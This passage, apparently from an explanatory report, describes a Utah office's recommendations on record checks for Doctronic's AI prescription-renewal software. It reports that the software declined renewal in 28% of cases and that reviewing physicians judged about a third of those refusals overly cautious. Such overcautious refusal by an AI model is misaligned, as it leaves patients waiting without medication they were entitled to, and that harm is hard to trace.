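The office recommended that Doctronic ask for each patient's full medical record or offer a free telehealth appointment, and write down the reason if a patient declines both. Requiring the full record would have been safer for some patients but would have shut out others, because by one estimate about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

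A wrong renewal can cause bleeding, and a wrong refusal can leave the patient without tablets. The physician named on the prescription and the company's insurer may have to pay for harm from a wrong renewal, but harm from a wrong refusal is harder to trace to anyone. Doctronic's software declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and reviewing physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious, or about 9 in every 100 requests. How long those patients wait depends on how soon a doctor can review the case.
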